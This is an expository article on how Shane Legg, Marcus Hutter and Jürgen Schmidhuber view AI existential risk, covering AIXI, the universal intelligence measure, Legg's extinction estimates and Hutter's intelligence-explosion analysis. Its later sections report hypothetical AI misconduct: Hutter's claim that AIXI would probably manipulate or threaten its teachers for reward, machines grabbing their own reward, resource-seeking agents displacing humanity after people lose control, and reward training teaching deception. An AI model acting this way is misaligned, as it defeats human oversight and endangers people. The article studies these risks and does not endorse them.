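# Views on AI existential risk among the founders of universal AI: Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber

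## The three researchers and the theory they shared

Shane Legg, Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists who worked at the same Swiss research institute at various times between about 2000 and 2008. There they helped to build universal AI, the mathematical theory of an agent that acts as well as possible in any unknown computable environment. All three took the idea of machines smarter than people seriously when most researchers considered it science fiction, but they came to different views of what such machines would mean for humanity. Legg ranked AI first among the century's extinction risks. Hutter described what superintelligent agents would probably do but declined to say whether that would be good. Schmidhuber expects machines to spread through space and lose interest in humans.

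An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The latter includes a world in which people survive but can never again shape their own future. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, defines the term slightly differently, as any risk morally at least as grave as human extinction. Under either definition, people can disagree about how bad a given outcome is. For example, someone who regards intelligent machines as humanity's proper heirs can agree that people might die out and still deny that anything of lasting value would be lost.

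### The institute near Lugano

The institute was IDSIA, the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence, near Lugano in southern Switzerland. American Scientist's author profile *Jurgen Schmidhuber* lists Schmidhuber as its codirector. According to the AbeBooks description of Hutter's book, he took a doctorate in theoretical particle physics, spent five years developing algorithms at a medical software company, and then worked for four years as a researcher at IDSIA. A grant that Schmidhuber held from the Swiss National Science Foundation supported at least part of that work, including a 2002 paper, according to the reference list in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, a 2011 interview.

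Legg was Hutter's doctoral student. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg writes that he did essentially all of the research at IDSIA over about four years, funded by Swiss national grants. He defended the thesis at the University of Lugano on 17 June 2008. The university's announcement, also titled *Machine Super Intelligence* (USI, 2008), lists Hutter as research advisor and Schmidhuber as co-advisor. By then Hutter had a post at the Australian National University in Canberra.

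The three contributed unequally to the theory. Hutter created its central object, an ideal agent called AIXI. Legg wrote an introduction to it for non-specialists and worked with Hutter to turn it into a measure of intelligence. Schmidhuber helped run the institute and worked on related designs, including the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Legg says the Gödel machine does not derive from AIXI, though both draw on the same mathematics of programs and probability. So when Schmidhuber talks about the future of AI, he often has in mind a different machine from the one Hutter and Legg analysed.

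### From prediction to action

The theory starts from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s work on predicting sequences. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone expects 10. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Solomonoff made this preference exact with a method that keeps every computable explanation that fits the data and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express.

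A Solomonoff predictor's forecasts have no effect on what comes next, just as an astronomer's forecasts have no effect on the planets. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the method to agents whose actions change what they observe next.

In this set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's only task is to collect as much reward as it can over time. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, two heads will come up 81 per cent of the time, and a player who keeps guessing one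 will do badly. The agent does not know beforehand which coins it faces, so to do well it has to work this out from the results. Chess fits the same scheme, and Legg suggests that landing an aeroplane and writing an award-winning novel do too.

An agent that knew its environment exactly could plan by searching through all possible futures and taking the action with the highest expected reward. A general agent lacks that knowledge, so Hutter had it use Solomonoff's weights for all computable environments. If the shortest program that describes an environment is K bits long, the environment gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The weight is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

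AIXI forms a weighted mixture of all these environments:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x_{1:n}\mid a_{1:n})$$

Here ν stands for an environment, a for the agent's actions and x for the observations and rewards that come back. As the agent gains experience, the mixture shifts weight toward environments that predicted its observations well. For each available action, AIXI averages the total reward over the mixture and every possible continuation, assuming that it will keep choosing well. It discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite, then takes the action with the highest average.

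Suppose, for example, that only two environments were possible, one with K = 3 and one with K = 5. In the simpler environment, going left always gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In the other, the rewards are reversed. Going left has a weighted value of 1/8 and going right has 1/32, so the agent goes left. If it receives no reward, it rules out the simpler environment and goes right from then on. AIXI does the same with infinitely many environments and indefinitely long plans.

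No computer can run AIXI, because there is no general procedure for computing K, and even if K were known, the search through all futures would be too large to carry out. AIXI defines ideal behaviour that real programs can only approximate. Hutter proved that it eventually performs optimally in every environment where a general agent can do so. For this reason, Legg treats it as a theoretical model of a superintelligent machine, meaning one far beyond human level across cognitive tasks.

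### A score for intelligence

If AIXI is the ideal, other agents can be scored by how near they come to it. Legg and Hutter began from the other end, with what psychologists and AI researchers had meant by the word "intelligence". *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) puts the number of definitions they surveyed at about 70. From these Legg and Hutter distilled a working definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned it into a formula piece by piece:

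$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The agent is π, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. For each environment μ, V is the agent's expected total reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. The agent's universal intelligence is the sum of these values, each weighted by the same 2^(−K) as before.

Take an agent in a world with just two environments, where K is 3 and 5. It expects a total reward of 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other. Its score is

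0.8 × 1/8 + 0.4 × 1/32 = 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125.

A second agent with these results reversed, 0.4 in the simpler environment and 0.8 in the one that is harder to describe, scores 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The two agents have the same average performance, but the measure ranks the first well ahead because it gives more weight to the simpler environment, where the first agent does better.

The full measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, one that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it is excellent in one fairly complex environment and useless in nearly all the others. AIXI has the highest possible score.

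*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a rival way of comparing agents, objects that the score depends on the choice of reference machine, in effect the programming language used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language alters K by no more than a fixed number of bits, and that for reasonable languages the number is small. This defends K better than it defends the score, because a few bits hardly matter in the description of a long string, but every extra bit halves an environment's weight in the score. If a different language swapped the two lengths in the example, the first environment would have K = 5 and the second K = 3. The first agent would then score 0.075 and the rival 0.1125, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

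*Intelligence via ultrafilters* also objects that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the environments at or below that length. If law and medicine take long programs to describe, an agent could excel at both and barely raise its score. K cannot be computed, so neither can the score. Legg and Hutter accept this last point and compare their measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests can fully check but which still gives test designers a target.

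These faults would be serious in a benchmark, but they matter less for how the three researchers use the theory. They use it to picture a machine that is extremely good at getting reward in any environment, and that picture does not depend on exact scores.

### What the theory leaves open

The reward comes from outside the agent. Legg and Hutter state that they have "not said anything about what causes different levels of reward to occur", and they count this as a strength because it lets one framework cover every goal. It also means that the measure does not assess whether a goal is good. The sum includes environments that reward curing a disease and environments that reward spreading it, and weights them by program length alone. A machine with a very high score would be highly capable of either. Hutter writes in his book, in a passage that AbeBooks reproduces, that AI systems should be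 useful to humans, but this is his own wish and the equations do not require it.

The theory is also vague about where reward comes from. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe has no built-in reward for particular agents. In people, reward is internal, as when touching something hot causes pain. But if an artificial agent had complete control of its own reward, the perfect agent could simply give itself the maximum for ever, which they compare to taking drugs. They say that a more accurate model would add a separate goal system to interpret the state of the world and reward the agent accordingly, but for simplicity they treat that system as part of the environment. Anyone worried about a real machine would want to know who controls the goal system and whether the machine could seize it, and the basic definition covers neither question.

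Legg and Hutter also treat consciousness and emotion as relevant only so far as they measurably affect performance. That choice is defensible in a definition of competence, but it means the theory cannot be used to judge whether a future full of high-scoring machines would contain anything worth having. Its founders had to answer that question on other grounds. In 2007 Legg and Hutter described a high-scoring agent as an "impressively powerful and flexible piece of technology" with many potential uses. A year later Legg, writing alone about the same mathematics, said that a superintelligent machine would have immense implications for humanity, and that even a small chance of building one in the foreseeable future was reason to start thinking seriously about it.

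### Alexander Kruel's interviews

The best-known early statements by Legg and Schmidhuber on the danger of AI come from email interviews by Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu on LessWrong. This community blog grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) places the interviews between 2011 and 2013. Kruel told the experts that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and wanted to gauge how academics saw the risks. The LessWrong index lists 36 participants, including the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

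Kruel asked when human-level AI would arrive, how fast it might then improve itself, how likely it was to wipe people out, and whether researchers should work out how to make it safe before building it. On the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI*, Kruel says that he twice asked the site's readers to refine the questions and revised them both times. In the interview with Schmidhuber, posted on 15 June 2011, he asked for the probability "of us being wiped out by badly done AI" and set no time limit. In the last version, he asked about extinction within 100 years, assuming that someone has built a self-modifying AI without proof that it is safe. The probabilities given in reply to these two questions cannot be compared.

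The series is also a poor guide to what the field as a whole believed. Kruel reported in the Schmidhuber interview that most of the experts he had written to had not answered, and that a few had answered but asked him not to publish their answers. The series is much better evidence of what Legg and Schmidhuber thought, since it quotes their own words. Schmidhuber pasted in passages from his published papers, so some of his answers are more considered than the interview format suggests.

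Hutter is not among the 36. The fullest early source for his position is his academic article *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012), in which he uses the formal theory to consider what superintelligent agents might do. He had a whole paper to qualify his claims, whereas Legg and Schmidhuber were answering a stranger's email.

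## Shane Legg: extinction as a real possibility that nobody can estimate well

Legg answered Kruel's questions in 2011, about a year after cofounding the AI company DeepMind. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered biological pathogen "a close second", though he admitted knowing little about pathogens. When Kruel asked how likely it was that badly done AI would cause human extinction, Legg replied "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said he did not think anybody had a good estimate.

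### What the 5 to 50 per cent covers

Legg thought that humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction within a year of something like human-level AI and extinction within a million years, and his range covers only the one-year case. It also applies only if, as Kruel's question stipulated, somebody has built the AI badly. Estimating the overall chance of extinction would mean multiplying the range by the chance of badly built AI, which Legg did not give. If that chance were one in five, the range would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent. But the one-year window leaves out slower disasters, such as machines displacing people over decades.

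Popular accounts tend to leave all this out. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction written about two years after Google bought DeepMind, quotes Legg on "the number one risk for this century" without the range. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a repost of a 2017 Business Insider profile, quotes the start of his answer about extinction but stops just before the figures. Readers of either could easily conclude that Legg thought extinction likely.

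The ranking does not support that conclusion. A risk of 1 per cent can come first if all the others are smaller, and Kruel had asked which risk would be worst if nobody did anything to reduce it. The range supports the conclusion only if one reads just the top end. Legg said that the odds might be one in twenty or might be even, and that he had no good way to choose between them. That is alarming, but it is more an admission of ignorance than a high estimate. The uncertainty remained fifteen years later, when the journalist Daniel Wood (2026) reported in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* that the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton considers the risk of losing control significant and says that experts are guessing at the odds.

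### From a human-level machine to extinction

Legg had given his reasons for worrying in the last chapter of his 2008 thesis, starting with a physical comparison of brains and computers. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of the time could use 10 megawatts, 400,000 times as much. Signals travel along nerve fibres at up to 75 metres a second, and Legg put the speed in a chip's wires at about 4 million times that. He concluded that if the brain is a machine, it is certainly not the most intelligent one that could exist. He allowed that humans might still be unable to design a better one.

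Legg wrote that soon after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, somebody would "for sure" build a much larger and more powerful one. He then quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still.

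By 2011 Legg was more cautious about an intelligence explosion. He told Kruel that the people who understood the first human-level system would probably scale it up well beyond human level themselves. The machine would be likely to improve itself only after that, and he did not know how fast it would do so. Self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even theoretically optimal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from extra computing power.

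Chess shows how that could happen. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a program that checks every continuation needs 30 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about two moves further ahead. Real chess programs do better by ignoring unpromising lines, but Legg did not claim to know whether intelligence in general allows shortcuts of that kind.

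Legg's colleagues still consider both routes from 2011. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for a DeepMind institute that Legg helps to lead, lists four paths to superintelligence: larger models trained on more data, new technical paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. Only the last is Good's intelligence explosion, so doubts about self-improvement do not rule out superintelligence.

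Legg had little doubt that a superintelligent machine would be extremely powerful. In his thesis he quoted Lord Acton's remark that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and added that a superintelligent machine would come close to having such power. This follows from his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which includes getting past people who stand in the way. In an online discussion of whether a superintelligence would think about God, he wrote that "there is very little that can stop" such a machine on a mission, except perhaps another superintelligent being. He told Kruel that a machine that decided to get rid of humans would probably do so "pretty efficiently". For the same reason he thought prolonged human suffering quite unlikely, and he did not expect anyone to design machines to cause it.

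This argument has a gap at the word "decided", because Legg did not tell Kruel why a machine would want to remove people. In the thesis he wrote that power is neither good nor evil and that it "amplifies intention". The outcome therefore depends on what the machine is trying to do, which his definition of intelligence leaves open. This helps to explain why his range is so wide. For humanity to die out within a year of human-level AI, the machine would have to become much more capable within months and have a goal that led it to kill everyone. Legg said he did not know how fast the improvement would be, and he did not estimate how likely such a goal was.

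The thesis is also more hopeful than the quotations from it suggest. Legg thought that careful preparation might bring "an age of prosperity unlike anything seen before". But he worried that if people waited until intelligent machines seemed close, they would have too little time to think the problem through. Moral ideas usually develop more slowly than technology, he argued, and people had debated even racial and gender equality for centuries.

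Three years later, he told Kruel that awareness of the risk was too low, but that raising it could also do harm. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He wanted much more money for work on the risk, but he doubted that money alone would help and thought it might even make things worse. He thought the main obstacle was cultural, and that serious study of the subject would stay on the fringe until people believed human-level AI could arrive in their own lifetimes.

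### The Halloween scenario

In 2009 Legg had already turned these fears into a forecast. On Halloween that year he gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist group UKH+. David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes the last of its 43 slides, which set out how things might stand by the early 2020s:

1. Desktop computers that perform a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations a second, are widely available.
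2. AI researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks, a type of layered neural network.
3. Scientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.
4. Many research groups are therefore working on general AI with a brain-like design.
5. Some of them get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which run at an exaflop, or 10^18 calculations a second.
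6. There is still no practical theory of Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme of designing AI whose goals are reliably good for humans before anyone builds it.

The danger lies in the jump from desktop to supercomputer. In his thesis Legg had roughly estimated the brain's capacity at 10^16 operations a second, from about 10^14 synapses and neurons that can fire about 100 times a second. A petaflop desktop would have a tenth of that capacity, and an exaflop supercomputer would have a hundred times as much. A group could get a program almost to human level on the desktop and then run it a thousand times faster on the supercomputer, without any machine having to redesign itself first. Wood writes that superintelligence might then suddenly come into being, with completely unpredictable results.

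Legg had some evidence for his premises. He described MC-AIXI, a program based on Hutter's ideal agent AIXI. The program had learned to play noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man without starting from the best tactics for any of them. He had also asked neuroscientists whether they would understand the brain's reward learning before 2020. They typically replied that they should understand it well before then and already had a decent outline.

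The hardware forecasts came close. Nvidia's fastest gaming card of 2022 performed about 83 trillion calculations a second at standard 32-bit precision, roughly a twelfth of a petaflop. It reached petaflop speeds only in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that neural networks can use. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed an exaflop in May 2022.

The premise about algorithms was right in substance, though wrong in its details. Researchers had largely abandoned deep belief networks by then, but other neural networks could write fluent text and working code. Legg later connected this success with the theory he had studied in Switzerland. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that large language models are extremely good sequence predictors. He argued that because AIXI is Solomonoff's predictor with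 search and reward added, a good enough predictor already solves much of the problem.

The premise about the brain is harder to judge because "fairly well" is vague. By 2020, neuroscientists had good evidence that certain dopamine cells signal the difference between expected and actual reward, but they were far from a full account. The builders of the leading systems did not wait for one. Many groups pursued general AI, as Legg had predicted, but few copied the brain, and the leading companies bought or rented computing clusters instead of asking for time on national supercomputers.

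The last premise held completely, since no practical theory of Friendly AI existed in the early 2020s or exists now. In late 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

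Most of the scenario came true in some form, but superintelligence did not suddenly appear, because good learning algorithms and fast computers had not produced an almost human-level program by the early 2020s. Legg told Patel that language models still lacked episodic memory, which lets a person hear a name once and recall it the next day, and that they tended to give the first answer instead of reasoning step by step. The thousandfold jump did not happen either. Researchers needed very large clusters to get impressive results at all, so they had no nearly finished program on a desktop that they could move to a bigger machine. Wood had thought it reckless to hope that general AI would take longer than Legg expected, but it did.

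### Legg's public statements from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic also signed it, so the subject was no longer a fringe concern. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 5 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50. Legg's signature is therefore consistent with what he had told Kruel but gives no new information about his estimate.

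His view of whether the problem could be solved had changed much more. In 2009 he had expected no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s. In a 2023 TIME profile, he put the chance of solving the alignment problem by 2028 at 70 per cent. By alignment he meant getting powerful AI systems to behave as their creators intend, without developing harmful goals of their own. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists had not revised their views accordingly.

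This leaves a 30 per cent chance of failure by 2028. Using that figure for the missing chance that people do AI badly would make the 2011 range 1.5 to 15 per cent. Legg has not made this calculation, and it combines figures given twelve years apart. But it shows that optimism about alignment can lower the estimate a good deal without making it much more precise, since the top of the range is still ten times the bottom.

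Legg explained his optimism more fully to Patel. Trying to contain or limit a very capable system is "probably not a winning strategy", he said, so its makers have to give it good values from the start. He wants AI systems to approach hard moral choices as people do, by thinking through the options, predicting what each would lead to and judging the results against their values. People would check both the systems' reasoning and their decisions. On this view, greater capability helps with safety, because a system that understands the world poorly or reasons badly cannot be reliably ethical.

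Patel objected that people mostly worry about whether a powerful system will care about ethics, not whether it will understand ethics. A model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics, so something has to make it follow the principles its makers chose. Patel added that rewarding a system whenever it seems to behave well might teach it to deceive. Legg agreed that training by reward "does have some dangerous aspects", and said that people should specify the principles and then keep checking that the system applies them. This plan is sensible for a system whose reasoning people can follow, but it is less reassuring for the machine in Legg's thesis, which would be far more intelligent than the people checking it and could perhaps hide what it was doing.

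Some people who share Legg's view of the danger think the work should stop. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, an American polling and advocacy group, told TIME that the risks justify halting the development of ever more powerful systems. TIME noted that Legg himself acknowledges that these risks are enormous. Legg answered that "the world could become a much, much better place" with help from a very capable and ethical machine. That reply depends heavily on his estimate that alignment has a 70 per cent chance of success. Someone who put the chance at only 20 per cent could accept everything Legg says about the benefits and still agree with Colson.

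Legg has also come to expect AGI to arrive more gradually. In 2011 he complained that "human level" was vague because a machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now expects full AGI, which covers even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after a machine can do the cognitive tasks most people can. If he is right, much of the risk may fall outside the window he chose in 2011, the year after the first human-level system.

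In September 2026 Legg told the Financial Times that AI capabilities were advancing "very, very fast" and that the industry must not let them get ahead of safety, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). He rejected claims by the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia that AGI had already arrived. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without stopping research altogether. Legg called the idea worth considering but said that those involved still had to discuss seriously how to carry it out.

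By then, the race Legg had feared in 2011 was partly visible. 凤凰网 also describes an essay by two of his DeepMind colleagues, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who warned that the reasoning of OpenAI's newest model was becoming harder to follow and that competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix this. Legg had told Patel in 2023 that DeepMind, which is one of the competitors, had probably sped up progress in capabilities, though he thought much of it would have happened before long anyway. When Patel asked whether companies should commit to pausing or slowing down if their systems reached certain capabilities before safety measures were ready, Legg said that this was sensible but that it was "quite hard" to write down concrete rules.

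## Marcus Hutter: what superintelligent agents would do, without a verdict on whether that is good

In his 2012 article *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter considered what superintelligent machines would do with their abilities, a question Legg had mostly left open. The article gives no odds of human extinction. Hutter was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued in 2010 that machines could design ever more intelligent machines until intelligence exploded. Hutter agreed with almost all of this. But Chalmers had deliberately avoided defining intelligence, and Hutter thought that without a definition nobody could say what a society of such machines would be like, or even who would notice the explosion.

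In the article, Hutter imagines a society of software agents in a virtual world. They might start out as scans of human brains or as AI programs, and they are intelligent enough to design their successors. He calls these agents insiders and ordinary biological people outsiders. The insiders speed up for a reason Solomonoff gave in the 1980s. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years. Once AIs do the research, the speed doubles every two years of their time, so after the first doubling the next takes only one year of ours, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that he thinks the world could still change enormously first.

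Thinking faster does not necessarily mean thinking better. If the whole virtual world sped up evenly, its inhabitants would notice nothing unless they looked outside, where everything would seem to slow down. Hutter therefore treats a speed explosion as certain in his scenario but leaves open whether intelligence would explode too.

### Inward and outward explosions

In an inward explosion, the amount of matter stays fixed and the insiders turn it into better and better computers. At first, outsiders could record what the insiders were doing and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. At a thousand times human speed, insiders would live through almost three years for every day outside, and a person who took ten seconds to answer a question would keep them waiting for nearly three hours. Eventually the recording equipment would be too slow, and people could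 measure only crude physical properties of the machines. Connecting human brains to the computers would help for a while, but the artificial part would keep growing until the biological part was no longer needed.

Hutter also argues from information theory that a very advanced society might look like random noise to outsiders. Its members would have good reasons to compress their data, because compression saves memory and brings out regularities. Perfectly compressed data look exactly like random noise, since any pattern an observer could still spot would allow further compression. An inward explosion would therefore baffle people outside, but it would not necessarily harm them.

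In an outward explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but take up more and more matter. Hutter says this will threaten people outside the virtual world, who have to compete with the machines for resources and, as the inferior side, "probably only have the option to flee". Fleeing stops working once the machines expand fast enough, and the only theoretical limit on their expansion is the speed of light. The outsiders' existence then ends or is "converted", by which Hutter presumably means that some of them would move into the virtual world as software.

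Computers are becoming both better and more numerous, and Hutter says external constraints will decide which kind of growth is faster. He sees some reasons for growth to turn inward: people can design virtual worlds to be as interesting as they like, while expansion into space or the deep sea is expensive. But an inward explosion has to stop once the matter has become computronium, the best computer that physics allows. After that, insiders could get more computing power only by taking more matter. So an inward explosion stays harmless only if the insiders are content with what they have, and Hutter expects they would not be.

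### Why the machines would seek resources

In Hutter's view, people would choose the first machines' goals and could try out many different ones. "But ultimately we will lose control", he writes, because the machines will build further machines and the process will develop its own momentum. He thinks some of what happens after that does not depend on the goals people first chose.

His reasoning is evolutionary. Computing resources are limited, and agents that want them will tend to acquire more than agents that want something else. Agents with more resources multiply, and the others die out. Before long the society consists mainly of agents whose goal is to compete for resources. Adding more computers would not end the competition, because the agents would soon use them up.

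Resource-seeking agents would need only a small reproductive advantage to become most of the population. Suppose they start at 1 per cent and leave 5 per cent more copies per generation than the rest. After about 190 generations, they would make up 99 per cent. That would take several thousand years for humans, but about eight days for programs that copy themselves once an hour.

Legg gave no reason why a machine would decide to get rid of people, but this argument does. On Hutter's account, competition favours agents that want the resources people are using, so nobody has to give a machine a hostile goal. Hutter does not expect constant war among the machines; he expects them to limit their hostility when it suits them. He points out that human societies have largely replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. That reason for restraint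 would do little to protect people who could neither fight back nor offer much in trade.

The weakest step in Hutter's argument is the loss of control, which he mostly asserts. He says that resisting technology and market forces is politically very difficult, and gives the slow progress on climate change as an example. He also compares humanity to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but lacks the engines. He thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people decide against it, and he does not consider even that very likely. These are reasons to expect that someone will build the machines, but they do not show that the builders would be unable to control them.

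The evolutionary step also needs conditions that may not hold. Selection works on differences that agents pass on to their copies. In animals those differences arise partly from copying errors, but a program can copy itself exactly, and an agent that cared about its goal could check that its copies shared it. Many agents must also be competing freely. Hutter acknowledges this last condition and describes two exceptions, a world with a single mind and a tightly regulated society in which a powerful government quickly removes anyone who breaks the rules. Such a society might be more peaceful, but he suspects that it would have to give up privacy and much individual freedom. He then considers only worlds shaped by evolutionary pressure, so he predicts that the machines that seek resources will take over only if many machines compete and nobody regulates them.

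### Whether intelligence has an upper limit

Hutter's theory seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. AIXI has the highest possible score on the universal intelligence measure, so intelligence by this measure cannot grow without limit.

He illustrates this with two games. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, there would be strategies that never lose, and a player who had learned one could not become any more intelligent. Faster computers would only shorten the time per move. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is far too long for any real computer. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

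Whether that approach counts as an explosion can depend on the scale. Suppose that perfect play scores 1 and that at time t the best program scores t. On this scale progress is steady and stops at 1. But Hutter points out that one could also measure the program's intelligence as

$$\frac{1}{1-t}$$

A program that scores 0.9 on the first scale scores 10 on the second, and one that scores 0.99 scores 100. As the first score approaches 1, the second goes to infinity, though the program plays the same on both scales. Hutter finds the first scale more natural, because a player at 0.999 is only slightly worse than a perfect one. So a steeply rising graph of machine intelligence proves little until someone justifies the units.

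A limit on intelligence would protect people only if they were already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, though he says he cannot rule it out. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should stop near humans. Machines can also surpass people without reaching the limit, as in chess, where the best programs beat every human player although none plays perfectly.

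A very small difference near the limit could also be decisive. Hutter compares it to a race in which a fraction of a second separates the winner, who takes everything, from the rest. He admits the comparison is loose, but the point follows more exactly from the formula for the score. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe can add at most 2^(−30), or about a billionth, to an agent's score. Two agents could therefore have almost identical scores even if only one could cope with an environment on which survival depended.

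The threat to outsiders does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Hutter defines the outward explosion as the spread of computers of fixed efficiency, so machines only somewhat more capable than people could take over the available matter if they were numerous and fast enough.

### A society of AIXIs

If competition keeps making the agents more intelligent and AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible, the agents should become more and more like AIXI. Hutter concludes that this could eventually produce a society of agents that all try to act as AIXI would and fall short only because they have limited computing power. He finds this useful because AIXI is defined exactly, so mathematicians could study how such agents would behave.

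Hutter gives some provisional answers. AIXI would probably listen to a teacher and improve itself, since both help it get more reward, and it would copy itself if it expected the copies to serve its goals. It would probably also manipulate or threaten its teachers into giving it more reward. It would probably kill itself if it had learned to expect a heaven of endless maximum reward afterwards, but not if it had learned to expect hell. Hutter also asks whether pure reward maximisers would be egoists, psychopaths or killers, or whether they would be friendly, perhaps because they came to treat others' interests as part of their own. He does not answer that question.

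A society of AIXIs also poses a technical problem, because Hutter designed AIXI as a single agent facing a computable environment. In such a society, each agent's environment contains other AIXIs, which are not computable, so the original theory does not straightforwardly apply. Hutter later listed the restriction to a single agent among the theory's main gaps.

### How far Hutter is agnostic

In his closing remarks, Hutter says that he has considered which futures are plausible but not which are desirable. He left out the second question because it is unclear how much influence people have over the future ("Can evolutionary forces be beaten?") and because what is desirable is "necessarily subjective". He wonders whether "we" should mean all humans or whichever species or government is dominant when the question is asked. He mentions a few possible universal values, including diversity, Friendly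 AI and the long-term survival of at least one conscious species that appreciates the universe around it, but says that discussing them is beyond the scope of the article.

The last of these values would not require humans to survive. Hutter believes that any sufficiently high intelligence is conscious, so a society of machines could satisfy it without us. But he raises the idea only as a question, which is not enough to count him as a supporter of replacing humanity. He also predicts that life will lose much of its value once minds are easy to copy, but does not say whether he would regret this.

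His second reason is a view about ethics, and a scientist can reasonably say no more about it. But his first depends on whether people can influence the outcome, which is a factual question and central to any discussion of risk. The article describes a danger that people should try to avert if evolutionary forces can be beaten, and humanity's probable fate if they cannot.

Hutter is therefore only partly agnostic. He withholds a value judgement and gives no probability, and his firmest statement about timing is that this century "may" see a technological explosion. But he does expect that in an outward explosion, people would lose a contest for resources and then run out of places to go. Most people would call that an existential catastrophe.

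In the abstract for a $276,000 Future of Life Institute grant, *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023), Hutter proposed to extend his theory to address the control problem, which he wrote "might be the 21st century's most significant existential risk". This wording is very close to Legg's "number 1 risk for this century". Hutter describes the control problem as a principal-agent problem, in which people create a superintelligent agent to act for them and its interests may differ from theirs. Grant applicants have an incentive to stress the importance of their subject, and Hutter wrote only "might be". Still, he would probably not have written this if he thought the risk negligible or had no opinion about whether control was worth keeping.

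### Statements from 2020 to 2026

Hutter joined DeepMind in London in 2019 and discussed the dangers of reward the following year in *Marcus Hutter*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. His first example was a lift whose controller is rewarded for keeping waiting times short, so it picks everybody up and never lets them out. If time inside the lift counts as well, the controller may never fetch the people on the top floor, because the trip would delay the others too much. Hutter said that safety researchers worry about the same kind of mistake in more serious settings.

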